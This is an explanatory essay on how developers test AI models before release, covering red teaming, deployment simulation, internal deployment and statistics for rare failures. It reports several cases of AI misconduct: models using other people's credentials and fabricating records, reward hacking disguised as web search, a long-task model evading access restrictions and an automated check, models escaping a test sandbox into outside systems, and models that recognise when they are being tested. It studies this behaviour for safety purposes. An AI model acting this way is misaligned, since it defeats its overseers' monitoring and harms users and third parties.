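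Red teamers adapt to what the model does, so they can find some problems that testers didn't foresee. OpenAI has partly automated this with auditor agents, which keep changing a task and its surroundings to see how a model might misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then builds ordinary evaluations from the confirmed findings.

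A more awkward problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it at OpenAI by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

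A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so on its own. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of real conversations.

OpenAI reports a recent study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if models behave better when they believe someone is watching. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the test results. The test was still useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong rate, because models with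 better test scores tended to do better in real use.

### Outside evaluators

A developer's staff may share assumptions about where the dangers lie, and they have an interest in the release going ahead. OpenAI says it uses independent organisations because they bring other perspectives and methods. Its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include summaries of their findings. The organisations can also publish more detailed work after OpenAI reviews it for confidentiality and accuracy.

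OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a closer arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Until recently, these organisations mostly tested nearly finished models for dangerous capabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

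Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer. The team will test the claims that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong evaluations do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Users in a limited deployment could contribute very little to this work because they see a model's answers but not its training.

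The arrangement also restricts what the evaluators can learn and publish. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

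Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-level" access in September. thezvi welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in an NPR report carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

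The critics are right that Apollo has less access than an employee. The restrictions probably matter little for technical questions, such as whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model, since Apollo can test that itself. They matter more for finding out which questions to ask, because an employee who doubts one of the company's safety claims may not want to explain the doubt to Apollo if the company will know about it.

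But even with fuller access, evaluators would not learn how the public will use the model. They are specialists who design most of their own tests, so their results, like the developer's own evaluations, are a weak guide to ordinary use.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation uses real user requests instead of tasks that testers invent. OpenAI announced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams and colleagues describe it in detail.

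The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone discussed a tax return with GPT-5.2 for six messages and then asked it to check a sum, GPT-5.4 would receive the same conversation, including GPT-5.2's answers, and reply to that request. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Other language models count the known kinds, and the researchers use these counts to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the new model is released, they run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

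The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers pre-registered forecasts of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur, recording the forecasts and the scoring rules before they saw the outcomes. The behaviours ranged from producing forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already public but nobody on the team had looked at the results. Anyone deciding on the release in March would have had only the earlier forecasts, which compared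 less well with the alternatives.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its system cards and release decisions. These are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7. The simulation was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell by a third while the real rate rose from 53 to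 89 per 100,000 replies.

The simulation did less well against a much cruder method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 and was no better overall on the score the team had chosen in advance. Many of the rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these behaviours but don't know beforehand which ones they will be.

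#### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a behaviour nobody had looked for. The researchers call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. The automated audit detected it when the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, so the method could have revealed it before the actual release.

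This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the simulation after the fact. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that its method of generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be better.

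#### Evaluation awareness and rare failures

The simulated conversations contain few of the clues that let models recognise traditional tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This makes it less likely that the model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

Deployment simulation can't replace tests for rare dangers. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, yet a service with hundreds of millions of users could produce it every day. Red teamers can look for such a failure directly if they have some idea of what it is.

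Outsiders can do the same thing less accurately with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is surprisingly good for conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5, and it suggests that an independent group could check some of a developer's claims without seeing anyone's private messages. The models tested and the models WildChat's users had talked to all came from OpenAI, so the method may work less well for other companies.

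#### The version for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. It may read a folder, edit a program and send a request over the network, and each result affects what it does next. The developer often can't recreate the files and systems as they were at the time. If the developer instead connects an untested model to live systems, the model could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

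OpenAI's researchers took about 120,000 records of employees' work with GPT-5.4 in Codex and simulated how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same jobs. When GPT-5.5 called a tool, another language model generated a plausible response. The researchers gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

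The researchers checked the result by showing a third model a real record and a simulated one and asking which was real. The simulated record passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 in this way, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in employees' real work.

The judge in this comparison was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may notice what that judge missed. OpenAI acknowledges in its later account of its alignment tests that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. Evaluation awareness may therefore return when a simulation that was good enough for one generation of models is used to test the next.

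### What replay cannot supply

People change how they use a model when the model changes. Someone who discovers that a new model can handle a whole set of accounts will stop asking it about single sums and may stop checking its work. The messages replayed in internal testing come from people talking to the older model, so they don't reflect these new habits and include few requests for anything the older model couldn't do.

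The standard simulation also stops after one reply. An attacker whose request fails will reword it, and a lonely person who gets a warm answer may come back the next evening. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That result may hold for small steps between similar models, but the researchers say their study is not evidence that the forecasts are reliable when a model gains substantially new abilities.

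For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies of what the researchers call emotional reliance, slightly below the previous model's real rate of 12.6. GPT-5.4's real rate was 32.1. Users may have formed a new kind of relationship with the model, but the error could also have come from the simulated environment, as most of the large errors did. A developer would have to look at live conversations over some weeks to find out which.

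The study also leaves out many of the people who take part in limited deployments. Its ChatGPT data excludes Enterprise customers, API use, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file, and its Codex simulation covers only OpenAI employees. A forecast based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations would have been a poor guide to the GPT-5.6 preview, which did not include ChatGPT.

Most importantly, no user acts on the model's reply when a conversation is replayed in internal testing. A grader can count how often the model recommends a command that deletes files, but can't observe whether a user would notice the mistake, run the command or have a backup, and the harm depends on all three. In a limited deployment, the developer can see at least some of this, and participants can report the rest.

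For these reasons, a simulation works best as a screen before a live trial. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests changes to its customer service agents on simulated customers first. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The paper reports that the screen caught agents failing to use their tools properly, as well as a faulty technical configuration, so real customers did not encounter these problems. In the simulations, any tool that could change a customer's records returned made-up responses, so Nubank still decides what to deploy based on how real customers fare.

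Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, told Fortune in 2025 that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. The objection is fair when customers run into problems that internal testing would have found. It is weaker when a failure appears only with live users, because a full release would expose far more people to it.

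### Internal deployment and its risks

A developer can also observe real work and real consequences by giving the model to its own staff. Their work produces situations that a tester would be unlikely to invent. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off.

An AI company's staff are unusual users because many of them write software or do research, and they know what models tend to get wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that findings from its researchers' work may not hold elsewhere. It also says that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company doesn't learn what the model would have done next.

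#### The long-horizon model

Internal deployment revealed that OpenAI's model for long tasks, which the company withdrew from its staff and later restored, often kept trying when it met a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one case, the model had instructions to share a result only inside the company, but the task's instructions were to post results on a public website. It got around the restrictions on outside access and posted the result there. In another case, it disguised what it was doing so that an automated check would not recognise it.

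OpenAI concluded that its controls had focused too narrowly on single actions. Each step could seem acceptable even if the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the new model to remember them made it behave better.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the model with the new safeguards in a few of the work environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after access resumed. These results are useful evidence that the safeguards worked on known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the test reused old situations and OpenAI assessed its own results.

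OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but people outside the company had already seen the technique and used it in their own entries to a public competition. The result was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled it if it had been harmful. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that the company disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

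#### Why internal use can harm outsiders

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, warned in January 2025 that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected to safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before release. It argued that such tests make sense for cars and toys because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them.

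METR described three risks that a model can pose before its release. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue aims that nobody intended. A test before release prevents none of these if the company has already been using the model for months. Taking a model offline doesn't remove the risk of theft, since the weights still exist.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, adds that companies tend to give internal models their most valuable work, such as automating AI research. A model that was secretly working against its developer could then influence later models. Transformer notes that it might do this just by adjusting some numbers or leading researchers towards an unproductive idea, which would be hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer in advance. OpenAI's published account of the long-horizon model shows no sabotage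 of this kind, and the model seems to have been trying to finish its task.

Internal testing can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The public never had access to the versions involved, so restricting who could use them would not have prevented the break-in.

METR considers testing before release necessary. It recommended that companies also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, protect the weights, monitor what models do inside the company and tell the public how they manage these risks. It accepted that full openness can conflict with security. These proposals fit the evidence from 2026 well. OpenAI's staff found the long-horizon model's failures because they were using it under monitoring, and better tests at an earlier stage might have found some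 of them.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the High level. For models at the Critical level, it required them during development as well, whether or not the company planned a release. But a model can cause trouble well before anyone has rated it Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the events of the summer had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

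Internal testing faces lighter legal requirements. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws Transformer examined in July that was then in force. It requires frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for what they describe. The largest developers must also send regular assessments of these risks to a state office, but don't have to publish them.

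### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI can also stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is too weak, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

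During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and automatically stops a job if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. The company tightened these controls after a slow response in September. A monitor detected within 15 minutes that an agent had contacted an outside chatbot, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

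In internal deployment, OpenAI takes the model out of isolation and employees start using it for their everyday work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. The company first tests the model's alignment and whether monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier work in Codex. It then relies on the model's training, the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version has, and monitoring of all use. The monitors look especially for attempts to send confidential data without permission.

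External deployment brings in many more users, including some who want the model to do harm. OpenAI runs further evaluations before this stage, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious use across several accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show.

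日本時事新聞 describes trials with a small group of outsiders as part of external deployment, not as a separate stage. It lists Daybreak and Rosalind, a similar programme for the life sciences, among that stage's protections, as ways to keep powerful capabilities away from attackers. The safety review before external deployment therefore has to rely on tests, simulations and OpenAI staff's experience, and the company learns how other people use the model only after the review.

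## How many failures a small deployment can detect

The developer learns of a failure only if it happens during the trial and somebody notices it. Common failures usually appear within days. The developer can calculate in advance how likely a trial is to reveal a rarer failure. For the rarest failures, the chance is close to zero however carefully staff watch.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs independently in each conversation with probability p. The chance that n conversations all avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. Even when the expected number is one, there is about a 37% chance that no failure occurs.

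The rule of three estimates the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a trial without failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of trials of this size would end without a failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for small medical studies, because researchers may want a different level of confidence. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n.

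Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance also applies it to side effects found only after the drug is on sale, which can overstate how common they are. The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero.

### An invented trial

In an invented example, a developer gives a model to 1,000 users, who each have 10 conversations a day for 30 days, for a total of 300,000 conversations. After full release, the service handles 12 billion conversations a week.

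| True failure rate | Expected failures in the trial | Chance of at least one | Failures a week after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | almost 100% | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3 | 26% | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 3% | 1,200 |

If the trial ends without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the full service could still produce 120,000 failures a week. That may be tolerable if the failure is a badly formatted table, but not if an agent deletes a customer's files. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-10-million failure at least once, the developer would need 30 million conversations, which would require 100 times as many users or a trial lasting more than eight years.

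A single failure is useful because the developer can look for its cause, but it is weak evidence of the failure rate. One failure in 300,000 conversations is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000. After full release, rates in that range would produce between 1,000 and 220,000 failures a week.

How large a trial should be depends on what a mistake would cost. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and who initially finds it equally likely that the model is safe or unsafe. For this regulator, a clean result should be 100 times less likely from an unsafe model than from a safe one. The paper calculates that this takes at least 915 tests if the unsafe model does harm in 1 case in 100, 9,204 tests at 1 in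 1,000, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. (The simple formula above would give about half as many, so the paper's model is stricter.)

The invented trial is larger than any of these, but only if every conversation gives the failure a chance to occur. Suppose the failure is bad advice about combining two medicines, and one conversation in 1,000 is about medicines. The trial then contains 300 relevant conversations. Even if none of them contains bad advice, the model could still give bad advice in 1% of such conversations.

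The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, as in the last column of the table, but uses three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, a wider one adds replies that should have been refusals, and the widest also includes gibberish. A developer that chooses a definition after the trial can pick the one that makes its model look best.

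### Failures that monitoring misses

These calculations assume that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the developer should expect to detect the 1-in-100,000 failure 1.5 times instead of 3, and the chance of detecting it at least once falls from 95% to 78%. If no failures are detected, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 1 in 50,000, because the trial is equivalent to only 150,000 fully monitored conversations.

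Monitoring's recall is the proportion of failures it catches. A developer can estimate recall by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the monitors flag. But it can't plant a failure that nobody has imagined, and finding such failures is one of the main reasons to involve outsiders. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before accepting that there was none. This matters even more with a language model, because many of its failures look like good answers. A user who receives an invented legal citation may never check it, and an automated monitor may not either.

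Even if a monitor flags a strange reply, staff may dismiss it as a one-off. Williams and colleagues assumed they would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 real conversations, so their detection threshold was about 1 in 35,000. By the same standard, the invented trial could reliably reveal only failures that occur at least once in 15,000 conversations. The 1-in-100,000 failure would have a 0.1% chance of appearing at least ten times.

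### Conversations from the same user

One person's conversations with a model tend to resemble each other. Someone who uses it for accounting all month brings similar spreadsheets and asks similar questions, so the developer learns less from their 300th conversation than from a new user's first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike results are within one user than between users. With 300 conversations per user and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4. This reduces the effective sample from 300,000 conversations to about 75,000. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 in 25,000 on the failure rate, and the chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 failure falls from 95% to 53%.

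Applying the design effect to the rule of three gives only an approximation. The design effect describes how much dependence widens the uncertainty of an average, whereas the chance of seeing no failures depends on exactly how failures are spread among users. Suppose one user in 1,000 has an unusual file system that makes the model fail in 1% of their conversations, and nobody else encounters the failure. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000 and the correlation is still about 0.01. The trial will very probably reveal the failure if it includes such a user, but 37% of trials of this size won't include one. The exact chance of detection is 61%, which is somewhat higher than the approximate figure and much lower than 95%.

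Recruiting more users is therefore better than getting more conversations from each. If 10,000 people had 30 conversations each, the total would be the same but the effective sample would be about 230,000. But the developer would have to vet and support ten times as many people.

The same problem affects published test results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or almost no failures and found that they were counting different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, giving the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can go directly into the rule of three. If a developer reports only "0%", readers can't tell whether it saw no failures or rounded down. The audit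 covered one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

More conversations reduce the role of chance. They do nothing about a trial whose conditions differ from those after full release.

#### Unrepresentative users

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a model's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks a person brings to it. On this view, a reliability figure means little without a description of the intended use. If the trial's users are all programmers, doubling their number gives a more precise estimate of how often the model fails programmers.

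A varied group of users helps, but the developer then has to examine each part of it separately. If 50 of the 1,000 users in the invented trial write in Swahili, they contribute 15,000 conversations. If none of these contains a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for Swahili users is 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times higher than the bound for the whole trial.

#### Delayed harm

A 30-day trial can't reveal harm that takes 60 days to appear, no matter how large the trial is. If the model writes a program with a security flaw in the first week, the conversation may look like a success until someone exploits the flaw a year later. Users who join late cause a similar problem, because the developer counts their conversations in full but watches the consequences for only a few days. The developer can contact participants again months later, but by then it has usually decided whether to release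 the model.

#### Attackers who wait

An attacker who finds a way past the safeguards during a trial has good reason to wait until full release to use it. During the trial, the developer is watching closely and could fix the weakness before the model reaches most of the attacker's targets. After full release, the attacker is one of millions of users. The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is a fixed property of the model, but here the rate can stay at zero until the attacker chooses to act. Paying people to report such weaknesses may persuade some to come forward, but probably not those who expect to earn more from an attack.

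#### Effects that need many users at once

Some failures occur only when many people use the model at the same time. If a million agents read the same news and sell the same shares, the price may collapse even though each agent gave its owner reasonable advice. A trial with a thousand users scattered across several countries would not reveal this problem, because they would hardly affect the market. The developer can reproduce some of these effects by giving the model to everyone in one workplace or town, especially in a randomised study.

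#### Changes after the trial

A model that can tell a trial from general use might behave well until access widens. Vetted users, unusual account settings or a mention of the preview could reveal that it is in a trial.

The developer can also change the model's behaviour unintentionally by giving it new tools or rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a measured rate may be out of date within a couple of months.

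### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small trial. They used the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get 999 safe replies and then a harmful one. They call the probability of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability. A query can be informative even if its first reply was harmless, because one that fails once in 1,000 attempts is riskier than one that fails once in a billion.

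The method estimates the elicitation probability p of every query in the sample and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then ranks the queries to find what fraction exceed each score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction often falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the scores of rarer queries, such as the riskiest in 100,000.

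Suppose, again with invented figures, that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−3. The exponent has halved. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, giving 10^−1.5 (about 3%) for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10^−0.75 (about 18%) for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer that had seen no failures in 1,000 queries would learn that a deployment 100 times larger would probably include a query that fails about one time in six.

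#### How well it worked

The main test used model-written queries designed to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to the whole sample instead of its riskiest queries. A developer that underestimates the risk may release a model it should have held back.

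These percentages don't show how large some of the errors were. The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, although it shrank as the samples grew. To save time, the researchers also measured the probability of just one particular sentence in most of these tests, but a model can give the same dangerous information worded in many other ways.

In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers generated full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5, probably partly because the probabilities were higher, which left less room for large errors. The method also worked fairly well for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Using 100,000 system prompts, the researchers predicted how likely a model was to choose answers that would give it more power or keep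 it running. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

#### What it assumes

The forecasts assume that the sample and the eventual deployment contain the same kinds of queries, and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest taking the sample from past use or a small beta test, but acknowledge that people may use a more capable model in new ways. They tested the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, whereas the invented service handles 40,000 times as many conversations in a week as its trial did in a month.

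*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two ways the forecast can go wrong. The straight line may bend beyond the range of the sample, as it does for several common distributions, including the normal distribution. Or the deployment may include a kind of task too rare to have appeared in the sample. The line then describes only the other tasks, and the forecast may be much too low. This second problem is particularly serious for a limited deployment, because the developer has excluded many users and uses.

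Still, a developer could use the method to learn more from a trial by taking participants' queries, with their permission, and generating thousands of replies to each one without showing the replies to anybody. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during a deployment to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

### Newer methods in 2026

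The method's main practical weakness was the number of replies needed to estimate each elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to produce a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than they would by repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

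They also showed that testing a single reply to each request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with published weights, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A trial in which a few hundred people phrase their requests in similar ways could easily miss such a rewording.

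Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable. This is a fairly easy test, since both groups came from the same collection of rewordings. The method also requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that can recognise harm. The researchers tried it only on small models.

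Other researchers have tried different approaches to the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes a copy of the model's weights to make a chosen event more common, and has estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on small models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses more computing power on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause errors, then corrects its estimate for that selection.

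Outsiders usually can't see a frontier model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. The researchers used it, with as few as 200 evaluations, to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessively long answers to artificially generated prompts. The results allow comparisons between models, but the researchers warn that they do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

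It is also hard to tell which estimation method is best, because confirming a one-in-a-billion estimate takes billions of attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when an estimate is exactly zero. The weight on underestimates should depend on the failure, since an overestimate wastes some of the auditors' time but an underestimate may let a dangerous model through.

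Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a given set of requests, and researchers have had to use collections of harmful requests or artificial prompts. A limited deployment can supply more realistic requests. Since the developer already has the model's weights, it could use those requests to estimate rare failures offline, where nobody acts on the replies.

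## What early users have revealed about model behaviour

A developer can calculate its chance of seeing a failure only if it knows what counts as a failure. Early users have often been most useful in revealing failures that developers had not anticipated. OpenAI prepared for propagandists to misuse GPT-3, then found people using it to advertise dubious medical products. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot for harmful content, but some early users had such long conversations with it that its replies became hostile.

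### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving a small group of outside developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through its API, in a private beta. It reviewed what customers wanted to build and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. OpenAI designed its early rules and monitoring mainly around the dangers researchers had predicted, especially influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

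OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be, so it revised its monitoring. It also built classifiers for categories such as hate speech and self-harm, because academic tests often didn't resemble the problems it saw in practice. It used these classifiers to filter the training data of later models. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

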